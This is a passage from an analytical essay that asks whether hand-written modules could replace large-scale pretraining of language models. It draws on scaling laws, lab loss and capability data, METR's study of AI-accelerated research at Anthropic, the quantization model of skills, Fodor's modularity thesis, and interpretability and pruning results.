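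Even LittleLearner needed this kind of help. Gemini supplied the labels for the filter, rewrote about 9% of the text for the final phase of pretraining, and rewrote the conversations for fine-tuning. Without some conversations in the final phase of pretraining, neither LittleLearner nor its control could be tuned into a coherent chatbot. Language models also generated some of BDH-CQ's training data, namely the puzzles in the ARC-Heavy collection.

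A core with a few billion weights that looks up most of its facts therefore seems quite plausible, and it would be cheap to run. But training it cheaply would depend on a heavily pretrained teacher, just as the low price of modules depends on the frontier models that write them.

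## What scaling results say about pretraining

A few laboratories make the teacher models used to train today's small models. These laboratories would gain more than anyone from a substitute for pretraining, because they pay for the world's largest training runs. They also have first access to the AI agents that write the best modules. If modules were starting to displace pretraining, the change should be visible in how these laboratories make their models.

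In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, rejects the comparison with software. He grants that modern AI may look from afar like older software, with a separate technique for each capability, but says that most of these techniques only harness the intelligence a predictor gains from training on a very large body of data. He works for a company that has invested heavily in pretraining, so his opinion is weak evidence by itself, but the measurements he published with it are more useful.

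### A formula for the loss

A scaling law predicts a model's loss before anyone trains it. The best-known version comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who fitted it in 2022 to more than 400 training runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average loss per token, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because what people write isn't fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from using a finite network, and the third is the extra loss from training on finite text. Hoffmann's team estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

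For a network with a billion weights, the second term is 406.4 / (10⁹)^0.34, or about 0.35. The loss then depends on how much text the network reads:

| Training text | Third term | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million tokens | 1.95 | 3.99 | 54 |
| 20 billion tokens | 0.54 | 2.58 | 13 |
| 2 trillion tokens | 0.15 | 2.19 | 9 |

The first hundredfold increase in text lowers the loss by 1.41, and the second lowers it by only 0.39. This network is too small to reach a loss below 2.04, no matter how much text it is trained on.

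Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger network and more text. Hoffmann's team concluded that network size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate, which works out at around 20 tokens per weight. Under the 2020 law that Kim used to value the lookup tables, the best split was a bigger network and less text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) reports that later researchers traced that mistake to small test models, an incomplete count of the weights and a poorly chosen training schedule.

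Others have since corrected Hoffmann's version too. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data from a published graph and found that Hoffmann's constants fitted it badly. Their own constants raise β from 0.28 to 0.37 but change the losses in the table by no more than about 0.1. Muennighoff and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model can train on the same text about four times before repetition becomes much less useful than new text. Many recent models also send each token through only part of the network, so a single N no longer describes them. Developers routinely ignore the 20-token rule for small models, which need little compute to run once trained. Qwen3-0.6B, at 60,000 tokens per weight, is an extreme case.

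The formula has no term for modules, and a typical module would hardly change the loss. Suppose one token in 10,000 belongs to the answer of a long calculation, and a perfect arithmetic module cuts the loss on those tokens from 3 to 0. The average loss falls by 0.0003. The billion-weight network trained on 20 billion tokens could get the same improvement from about 40 million more tokens, or 0.2% more text. The gain is small partly because an average is a poor measure of narrow skills, and a user who needs the calculation cares about it a great deal. But such small gains also mean that modules could replace much of pretraining only if they improved predictions across a large share of text.

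### How laboratories made the strongest models

OpenAI's new data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses these data for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI measured each model after pretraining and before any post-training, on a fixed set of material from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. It reports log-perplexity, another name for the loss L.

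overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports a next-token loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a later model that started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the later model.

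Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data to confirm that pretraining is still improving. That seems right for code, but the measurements don't cover other kinds of text.

The speed of the recent fall is harder to explain. AI agents may have helped design the new training runs. But gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had instead failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once. If so, the fast pace probably won't last. In either case, OpenAI's strongest models got a good part of their advantage from new pretraining.

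They didn't get all of it that way. GPT-4o and o3, an early reasoning model, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out. These scores are apparently on the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which the research group Epoch AI uses to compare models over time. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one number. For a similar index of mathematics, Epoch models the chance that a model answers a question correctly as

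P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting all of these together lets Epoch compare models that took different tests.

On the ECI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 about 150. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166, the highest at the time, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since scored higher than all three. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 equal about a year and a half of progress at that rate. The index is a limited measure of useful ability. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026)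 tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as earlier models on three of four measures. Those three focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where software can check answers. The fourth, which allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up. The paper can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of inference compute (the computation a model uses while answering), because laboratories increased both at around the same time.

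In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would remain if pretraining stood still. With the loss of the underlying pretrained model held fixed, the ECI of open-weight reasoning models rose 52% as fast as that of the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). He is unsure whether this also holds for the leading laboratories' closed models.

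Taken at face value, Ivanov's figure means that about half of the recent progress didn't need better pretraining. This is the best evidence from ordinary practice for something like the reduction claim, since it shows that developers can improve ability in another way. Anthropic seems to agree, because it has warned that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. But this alternative is still training by gradient descent, and it works on abilities that pretraining has already brought within reach. The figure may also overstate how much progress was independent of better pretraining, because many developers distil their models from stronger ones, and part of the gain then comes from the stronger models' pretraining.

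### The same ability from less compute

The computing power and model size needed for a given ability have fallen quickly, which is the strongest argument that pretraining at today's scale is partly wasteful. According to Stanford University's AI Index Report for 2025, the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, in 2022 was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights. Two years later, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini did so with 3.8 billion. The price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 on MMLU fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024.

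Model size has fallen much more than pretraining has. Phi-3-mini has 142 times fewer weights than PaLM, but training it took only about 34 times less compute. It was also trained on over four times as much text, 3.3 trillion tokens compared with PaLM's 780 billion. Larger language models generated part of that text.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to find out where such gains come from. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public collection of text and a published recipe for building and training a model, then trained models on many combinations of the two. They couldn't compare losses fairly across different texts, so they compared scores on ten relatively easy benchmarks. With a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, which is tiny by current standards, newer text was worth a 12-fold increase in compute and newer recipes a 3.7-fold increase.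 Together they were worth about a 44-fold increase, or nearly a doubling every year.

The result suggests that most of the text in older collections taught the models little, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to pretrain less. It also fits Karpathy's complaint that pretraining data is mostly junk. But the better text came from collecting more widely and filtering better, and filtering still requires a very large amount of text to start with. None of the gain came from writing an ability directly into the model. If the makers of the newer collections chose text that resembles schoolwork, the easy multiple-choice questions probably also exaggerate the gain.

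### Gains that appear only at large scale

A common estimate, published by Ho and colleagues in 2024, is that better methods made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. If this gain held at every scale, a university group could now match a 2012 laboratory that had 22,000 times the group's budget. Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the gain holds at small scale by training models with and without the main inventions of the period.

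An invention's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same loss, so a method that needs a tenth of the compute has a gain of 10. On a small transformer, changes such as a better optimiser or a better way of encoding word order mostly had gains below 2. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gives a total of 21.7 over an LSTM, the standard language network before the transformer, but the actual combined gain was 7.9. Even with published estimates for inventions not tested in these experiments, including better data, the total for small models was under 100.

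They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, up to 29 million weights, and found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. This follows from the shape of the curves. Suppose the avoidable part of the LSTM's loss falls in proportion to C^(−a) as compute C rises, and the transformer's falls faster, in proportion to C^(−b). To match an LSTM with compute C, the transformer needs compute proportional to C^(a/b), so its gain is

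gain ∝ C / C^(a/b) = C^(1 − a/b)

If a were three-quarters of b, the transformer's advantage would grow as C^(1/4), so a budget 10,000 times larger would increase that advantage tenfold.

| Scale | Gain from replacing the LSTM with a transformer |
|---|---|
| Smaller models in the experiments | 7.9 |
| Larger models in the experiments | 29 |
| Typical budget in 2017, extrapolated | 77 |
| Typical budget in 2023, extrapolated | 352 |

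At the 2023 budget, switching from the 2020 scaling law to Hoffmann's adds a further factor of 3.7 and everything else adds a factor of 2.6, bringing the total factor to about 3,360. The two inventions that depend on scale account for 88% of this total on a logarithmic scale. In contrast, undoing four later improvements to the transformer barely changed how fast its loss fell with compute.

The extrapolation is long, since the largest model in the experiments is thousands of times smaller than PaLM, and a small error in either exponent would change the 352 figure a lot. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning transformers than LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better at scale than this comparison suggests. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data and included no inventions after 2023, which leaves out modern reinforcement learning. Patel and Han found a 12-fold gain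 from data at a small scale, four times what Gundlach's team allowed for. Small developers have therefore probably gained more than the under-100 figure implies, although the two studies measure gains differently.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the main finding and gives a simple model of an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the available algorithms and T is the training compute. A developer with T = 5 gains nothing if A rises from 5 to 50, whereas a developer with T = 50 goes from 250 to 2,500. The paper suggests another reason for the pattern. Laboratories were increasing their compute every year, so they looked for algorithms that work well with a lot of it. Better small-scale methods might exist that nobody tried hard to find.

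In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) replies that dependence on scale would barely slow a company that already has a great deal of compute. He guesses that AI companies measure progress every few months, at close to their current scale, so the gains they record are mostly ones they can use. This is reasonable, but it is little help to someone who hopes to use only a small pretraining run. If Gundlach's team is right, much of the well-known fall in the cost of training was available only to people who kept training at large scale.

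### Laboratories with fewer chips

Chinese laboratories provide a natural experiment because American export controls have restricted their supply of the best chips since 2022, making pretraining expensive for them relative to engineering. If writing modules were a good substitute for pretraining, these laboratories would have an unusually strong reason to do it.

DeepSeek's V3, described in a December 2024 technical report, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token, and it does much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek trained it in about 2.8 million hours of chip time on a weakened version of Nvidia's H100. Meta used about 31 million hours on full H100s for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which V3 beat on most of the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report. V3 took less than a tenth of the chip time but almost as much text: 14.8 trillion tokens, compared with over 15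 trillion for Llama. By 2026 DeepSeek was pretraining V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens.

A shortage of compute led DeepSeek to make pretraining more efficient and then to do more of it. V4.1-Flash's lookup tables are the closest thing in its design to separate parts, and their contents are also learned by gradient descent.

The experiment is imperfect for several reasons. Chinese companies have rented or bought advanced chips abroad, so they had more compute than the export rules suggest. They also learned from research published by better-equipped laboratories, and some of them probably distilled American models. All three would make a chip-limited laboratory look better than its own compute allows. The companies were also short of compute only relative to the American leaders, since millions of hours of chip time is a very large amount by any other standard.

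The best Chinese models have stayed some months behind the American ones. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes how smaller developers can keep catching up as better hardware and methods spread to everyone, and notes that they would catch up more slowly if the leaders kept more of their methods secret. A small gap might therefore reflect how quickly ideas spread rather than how little compute matters.

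### METR's study of research at Anthropic

Engineering became much cheaper in 2026, especially in American laboratories. Whether cheap engineering starts to replace training matters to a forecast about modules. The best evidence on how much cheaper it became is METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use.

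METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). It tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

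The estimate is fragile. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers it to 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative. The assessors saw that evidence and stand by their conclusion, but outsiders can't check it.

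Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster the researchers themselves must be. She treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and efficiency, so their growth rates add:

growth in capability = growth in training compute + growth in efficiency

If each contributes one unit of growth, the total is two. To double the total to four while compute still contributes one, efficiency has to contribute three, so it must grow three times as fast. Finding efficient methods in turn takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to

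√(labour × experiment compute)

and tripling it with the same compute takes nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. That is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report.

Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates from this that researchers' output has at least doubled if the code is as good as before, though some of his colleagues disagree. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, says that a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make that person 100 times more productive, because research gets stuck wherever the model's judgement is weak.

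In Cotra's calculation, a tenfold increase in labour only doubles progress because compute is needed both for experiments and for training the final model. A laboratory that could write abilities straight into its models would avoid much of this loss, since an engineer who worked ten times as fast would produce ten times as many modules. Cotra assumed this role for compute instead of measuring it, so the calculation illustrates how research at Anthropic probably works but doesn't prove it.

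### What the extra engineering buys

How laboratories use their agents is better evidence, and so far they seem to use them mainly to improve training. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, says that AI laboratories mainly care whether a new recipe makes training more efficient or produces smarter models. Pachocki expects a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining as early as 2027, with AI helping to find them. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, thinks AI could automate research on architecture and data selection for pretraining within two or three years. He also expects agents to become superhuman at engineering large computing clusters, which he thinks will make experiments far easier but won't make the models "dramatically different in nature".

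Reinforcement learning is the part of frontier training that most resembles software development. To teach a model to fix bugs or book flights, a developer builds an environment, which is a simulated task with a program that scores the result. Companies now sell these environments individually, and Lambert writes that more of these companies than he expected have passed $100 million or even $1 billion in revenue, though much of what they sell is poor. The growing library of environments resembles the growing library of modules that Percepta imagines, but the programmer of an environment only has to specify how to recognise success, which for many skills is much easier than specifying how to achieve it, as a module requires. Cheap engineering can therefore extend training to more skills without solving the coverage problem for modules.

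Agents that write good modules also write good environments, data filters and chip code, so when the price c of a module falls, the price of pretraining, on the other side of the cost inequality, tends to fall too. For modules to replace pretraining, their price has to fall faster, and none of these sources compares the two rates.

This evidence shows that pretraining works and still improves with more investment, but it can't establish that nothing else would work. Laboratories with large clusters and experienced training teams have good commercial reasons to improve what they have, and they may have overlooked alternatives for the same reason they may have overlooked good small-scale algorithms. The alternative also hasn't had a comparable trial. Agents that can write modules cheaply have existed for less than a year, and Rivadeneira Quintero's 55 sessions of up to 12 hours each total at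 most 660 hours of an agent's work.

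## Which capabilities resist being split into modules

The agents' trial was short, at a few hundred hours of work, but its results and the older attempts together show a clear pattern. In the table, "written" means that someone specified the behaviour without first fitting it to examples, as the coverage premise requires.

| Capability | Has anyone written it? | How | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
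| Exact arithmetic | Yes | Sah's circuits from formulas; Rivadeneira Quintero's agent-written modules | Unusual notation, long runs of carries |
| State tracking (following a situation as it changes) | Yes | Agent-written modules; Percepta's interpreter | Reading freely worded descriptions |
| Game heuristics | Partly | Astra's networks for Breakout and Go; Stockfish's old evaluation | Learned networks often judge positions better |
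| Fact storage | Yes | Cyc's assertions; Kim's records | Someone has to supply each fact, and stored facts don't combine by themselves |
| Fuzzy text tasks, such as spotting urgent emails | Hardly | Program-as-Weights makes adapters from descriptions, but it learned to do so from 10 million examples | Nobody can state the rules |
| Common sense | Partly | Cyc's 30 million assertions | Nobody can list what is missing |
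| Open-ended language | Only in miniature | A hard-coded translator for about 150 sentences | Exceptions, and the amount of background knowledge |
| Research judgment (choosing which questions and experiments are worth the time) | No | None of the systems attempts it | No specification, and no quick way to score a choice |

Writing modules works best where people know an exact rule and a computer can check the answer. Most failures come from four obstacles, all of which apply to common sense.

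### No one can state the algorithm

Language models' Python programs did badly on Yelp reviews because the models have trouble writing code that explains how to tell whether a review is favourable. Most people have similar trouble. They can tell whether a restaurant review is favourable, but they can't explain how in terms a programmer could use.

Trial and error can sometimes make up for a missing explanation if a computer can score each attempt. Research judgment lacks both an explanation and a way to score attempts, since it can take years to find out whether a line of research was worth pursuing, and nobody learns what the rejected ones would have produced.

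Handwritten digit recognition is the best counterexample. Nobody can state the rules for reading digits, yet Claude Fable 5.2 wrote a classifier that scored 71% before it was trained on any images. This suggests that a pretrained model can write weights that encode a fair amount of the knowledge people use but can't explain, although digits are an easy case because there are only ten fixed shapes.

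### The list of rare skills is very long

Even if an author could specify any single skill, there might be too many of them. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer a theory that makes it possible to estimate how quickly the list grows. They suppose that what a language model knows consists of separate units, which they call quanta. Each unit is a fact, an algorithm or some other basic skill, and a network has either learned it or not. The theory makes three assumptions:

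1. A network's loss depends only on which units it has learned.
2. Networks learn the most useful units first.
3. The frequency with which text calls on the units follows a power law.

The third assumption means that the k-th most common unit comes up with probability

p(k) ∝ k^−(α+1)

With α = 0.34, the thousandth unit comes up about 10,000 times less often than the first. Suppose that learning a unit lowers the loss by the same amount on every token that needs it. The remaining error, meaning the loss above the floor that even a perfect predictor would have, is then proportional to the total frequency of all the units the network hasn't learned. For a network that has learned the first n units, that total is roughly

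p(n+1) + p(n+2) + … ∝ n^−α

Michaud and colleagues wanted to explain how the average loss can fall smoothly while individual abilities appear suddenly. They trained small networks on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, some much more frequent than others. Each subtask went from unsolved to solved at a particular network size or amount of data, while the average loss across all of them followed a smooth curve with the same shape as a scaling law.

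The theory applies equally well to skills that people write. If each module supplies one unit, and authors write the most useful ones first, halving the remaining error takes 2^(1/α) times as many modules. The result depends almost entirely on α, and published estimates of α differ widely.

| α | Where it comes from | Growth in modules to halve the error | Growth to cut it by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
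| 0.34 | Hoffmann's team (2022), over 400 training runs | 7.7 times | 870 times |
| 0.083 | Michaud and colleagues, six models from the Pythia series | 4,200 times | 1.1 trillion times |
| 0.076 | The 2020 scaling law that Kim used | 9,100 times | 14 trillion times |

A library of 10,000 modules would have to grow to 77,000 to halve its remaining error on the first estimate, and to 91 million on the last. At a dollar per module, 77,000 modules would cost less than a programmer's salary, and 91 million as much as a large training run.

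The exponents differ so much partly because they describe different quantities. Hoffmann's team estimated the floor, the loss that nothing can remove, at 1.69 and fitted the exponent to the rest. The other two exponents describe the whole loss, which falls more slowly because so much of it is fixed. Halving the whole loss may not be possible. By Hoffmann's formula, a billion-weight network trained on 20 billion tokens has a loss of 2.58, and half of that is 1.29, which is below the floor. Since modules could only remove avoidable error, 0.34 is probably the better guide. But nobody can measure the floor directly, and a different estimate would change the exponent.

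The power law is a problem for pretraining too. In the theory, every unit takes up the same number of weights, and a network needs to see a minimum number of examples of a unit to learn it. At α = 0.34, halving the remaining error therefore takes 7.7 times as many weights and about 15 times as much text, because the extra units rarely come up. Together these require about 120 times the compute. A library of modules has to grow only 7.7-fold, since a rare skill need not cost more to write than a common one. (The number of pairs of modules that might conflict does grow 59-fold.)

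If this is right, modules should compete best with pretraining on rare skills, provided someone knows which skills to write, although the length of the list suggests the opposite. Pretraining doesn't need a list, because each rare skill lowers the loss on text that requires it.

Facts are the best counterexample, because a system like Kim's can quickly take in a very long list of them if someone has a source to copy from. A general module can also cover many items. For example, an arithmetic circuit can compute more sums than anyone could list.

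It is uncertain how well the theory describes real language models. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens, the loss dropped suddenly at one size, as it should if the smaller models lacked a single unit. On most tokens, it fell at several sizes, which suggests that predicting a typical token takes several units. If so, a module that supplied one of those units would provide only part of the improvement.

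The theory also predicts how fast loss should fall with more text, with an exponent of α/(α+1), or about 0.25 if α is 0.34. Hoffmann's team measured 0.28, but the corrected value is 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds a similar mismatch for the number of training steps: the theory predicts the effect of network size well but usually underestimates the effect of longer training. The paper proposes an alternative "domino" model, in which a network starts learning one skill when it finishes another. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites further evidence that skills depend on one another, including a study in which language models learned the components of a task before the task itself. If many skills build on others, someone writing modules can't just start with the most useful ones, because some of them won't work until their prerequisites exist.

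*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the theory to combine network size and unique text in one formula, since either can limit how many units a network learns. Under this formula, a bigger network gains little from text whose units it has mostly learned already. This would explain why making LittleLearner larger greatly improved its primary-school mathematics but barely helped with Grade 8.

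### Knowing when a module applies

A correct rule can lead to a wrong conclusion when it is applied to the wrong case, as Cyc's principle about bronze did with the melted statue. For common sense in particular, knowing when a rule applies is most of the skill, so a router that could always choose the right rule would already have most of the ability the rules were meant to provide.

Exact notation avoids the problem because it's clear that "48 × 17 =" calls for multiplication, even without understanding the rest of the page. Sah's arithmetic circuits stayed off in all 11,134 cases where they should have.

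Such a record might not be good enough for a large library, however. Even with no errors in 11,134 cases, the true error rate could be as high as one in 3,700 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). If a thousand modules each misfired independently at that rate, at least one would misfire on about 24% of inputs. The real rate may be far lower, but a developer would need much larger tests to know.

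Many large language models have some layers made of separate sub-networks called experts, with a small router that sends each token to a few of them. These routers work well with very few weights, so they seem to be a better counterexample. But each router receives a vector from earlier layers, which have already done much of the work of understanding the text. Gradient descent also trains the router and the experts together, without anyone having to specify what each expert is for. A router for written modules would have to match each request to a purpose that someone else had chosen.

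### Reasoning that can draw on anything

The philosopher Jerry Fodor found a similar limit to how much of the human mind is modular. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he argued that perception and the first stages of understanding speech are modular. The most important property of his modules is encapsulation, which means that a module can use only its own inputs and its own limited store of information. A standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other has them pointing inwards. The lines still look unequal after you have measured them, so the part of the mind that judges their length evidently can't use your knowledge that they are equal.

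Fodor thought that central cognition, which includes deciding what to believe, is different in two ways. He called it isotropic because anything a person knows might be relevant to anything else. Botany can bear on astronomy, for example, because tree rings record ancient bursts of radiation from space. He also called it Quinean, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, because how well a belief is supported depends on the whole system of beliefs around it. A scientist who gets a surprising measurement can blame the theory or the instrument, and the better choice is the one that leaves the simpler and more plausible overall picture.

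If Fodor is right, no one can write central cognition as a set of encapsulated modules, because whoever writes a module has to decide in advance what information it can use. He also doubted that science would explain central cognition at all.

Cyc's history supports his argument, since Cycorp switched off its most general inference engine and relied on the specialised ones.

Ok and Lee's science tables show that one part of the problem, finding a relevant fact, is easier than Fodor feared. Any row can be relevant to a question, and the search takes little compute. But because the system uses only the best row, it can't combine two facts from different subjects to rule out an answer, or discard a fact that fits badly with the rest.

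The philosopher Peter Carruthers disagrees with Fodor more fundamentally. He holds that the mind is modular throughout, and that flexible thinking comes from many modules sharing their results, partly through inner speech. Deng and colleagues' website assistant works a little like this, but its fixed decision tree prevents the unexpected connections that concerned Fodor.

Large language models weaken Fodor's pessimism more than his argument about modules. They often find relevant information that nobody pointed them to, so a computer can do something like central cognition. But gradient descent produced this ability from a large body of text, without anyone having to explain how it works. Percepta plans to leave this ability to the ordinary trained network.

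### How modular trained models are

If pretrained networks turn out to consist of fairly separate modules, it is more plausible that people could assemble a similar system from parts.

Addition is one of the best-studied cases. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined how three language models with 6 to 8 billion weights add two numbers below 100. The models represent a number a as a position along a line and on four circles, which go round once every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On a circle with period T, the position of a is

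(cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T))

Adding b means rotating further round each circle, like a clock hand. For 47 + 85, the position on the circle of 10 moves from 7 to 12, which is the same position as 2, so the last digit is 2. The circle of 100 gives 32, and the line shows that the total is above 100, so the answer is 132.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this explanation by inserting their reconstructed vector for a number partway through the model's computation of a different sum. This shifted the model's output towards the answer for the inserted number almost as strongly as inserting the real vector did. In GPT-J, one of the three models, 17 of the 448 attention heads accounted for 80% of the heads' effect on the answer.

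This circuit resembles a module in that a small part of the network does much of the computation. But the models also use the same representation of numbers for subtraction and, to a lesser extent, for multiplication and division, so removing it along with addition would damage those operations too. GPT-J gets only 80.5% of these simple sums right, which makes its circuit much less reliable than a written one. Although addition is well studied, researchers disagree about how models do it. Others think that models combine many rules of thumb, each carried by particular neurons.

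Recent evidence about individual neurons is more encouraging. Researchers used to think that a typical neuron had several unrelated functions, because a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. Cammarata, who works at the AI interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they misread the evidence. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative outputs, counted separately) have one main function, and another 7% or so have two related ones.

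Cammarata thinks most of the apparent confusion comes from neurons that start with one purpose and expand to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls his essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as a single job.

Networks also seem to use only a small share of their neurons at a time. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) describes another Goodfire result, in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by 2.9%. Different tokens activate different neurons, so this doesn't mean that 92% of the neurons are unnecessary. The damage is also larger than it sounds, because the 2020 scaling law predicts the same increase in loss from making a network about a third smaller.

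A neuron with one clear job is not a module in the sense required to replace large-scale pretraining. A neuron that responds to boats may contribute to predictions about novels, shipping news and insurance claims, each of which also uses many other neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that neurons in the models they and their colleagues studied rarely expressed two unrelated concepts at once, but that the models stored facts across many neurons.

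The connections are harder to interpret than the neurons. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) is mainly about strong connections that do nothing useful. A network squeezes many signals through a limited number of dimensions, so two components can have a large weight between them even if no real text ever activates both. A programmer who read the weights like source code would mistake such a connection for part of the program. Anthropic researchers had earlier found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku that went unused across millions of tokens.

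Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim to break networks down into understandable components and describe how they interact. Doing this completely has proven difficult, so the team now favours work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A Google DeepMind team had already moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering by December 2025 (Smith and others, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

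These decisions are only weak evidence that networks aren't modular, because Lindsey also gives reasons for them unrelated to how networks are organised, such as the need to find out why deployed models misbehave. But they do mean that nobody has a list of a large language model's parts, so a developer who wanted to rebuild one from modules would have to start without one.

### Specialists cut out of large models

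A company can extract a useful specialized model from a large one without understanding all of the larger model. Deus Experiments' *How do models lose weight without crying?* describes a method that runs a customer's typical queries through a pretrained model, searches for the parts that matter to the answers, and removes or compresses the rest without retraining any weights.

| Specialist | Cut from | Result | File size compared with the original |
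|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Inkling-2-Mini | Catches 98.67% of its targets, with false alarms on 5% of other inputs | 8.6% |
| Agent for command-line tasks | Qwen3.8-27B | 77.8%, compared with 74.7% for the full model | 35.9% |
| Function calling | Gemma 4 E2B | Matches the full model on 97.13% of cases it got right | 20.9% |
| Detector of AI writing | Gemma 4 E2B | Keeps 99.76% of the full model's correct decisions | 10.0% |

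These are the company's own figures, and the file sizes make the specialists look more separable than they are, because part of the saving comes from storing weights at less than the original 16 bits. The command-line agent's file size works out to 5.7 bits for each weight in the original model, so the company could have reached that size without removing any weights. The classifier is better evidence of separation because it keeps only 48 of every 128 experts, but it is also a much narrower skill. The pattern suggests that more varied tasks need more of the model.

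Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, studied the same problem in small networks, where they knew exactly which skills they had taught. They trained networks on two unrelated groups of tasks, then tried to keep one skill and delete the other. They removed the neurons that mattered least to the skill they wanted and briefly retrained the rest. The unwanted skill often partly survived because both skills used some of the same neurons. The skills were more entangled in some training runs than in others, even with the same network design and data.

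Further training with a penalty on the weights made the skills much easier to separate. The penalty adds up one term for each neuron:

penalty = λ · Σ √(sum of the squares of that neuron's weights)

Because of the square root, removing one neuron completely lowers the penalty more than shrinking several slightly, so training moves the skill into fewer neurons. The researchers could then remove more of the network, and the unwanted skill did not come back. In tests on handwritten digits and language models, they tentatively found that pruning a general network produced better small specialists than distillation or training from scratch.

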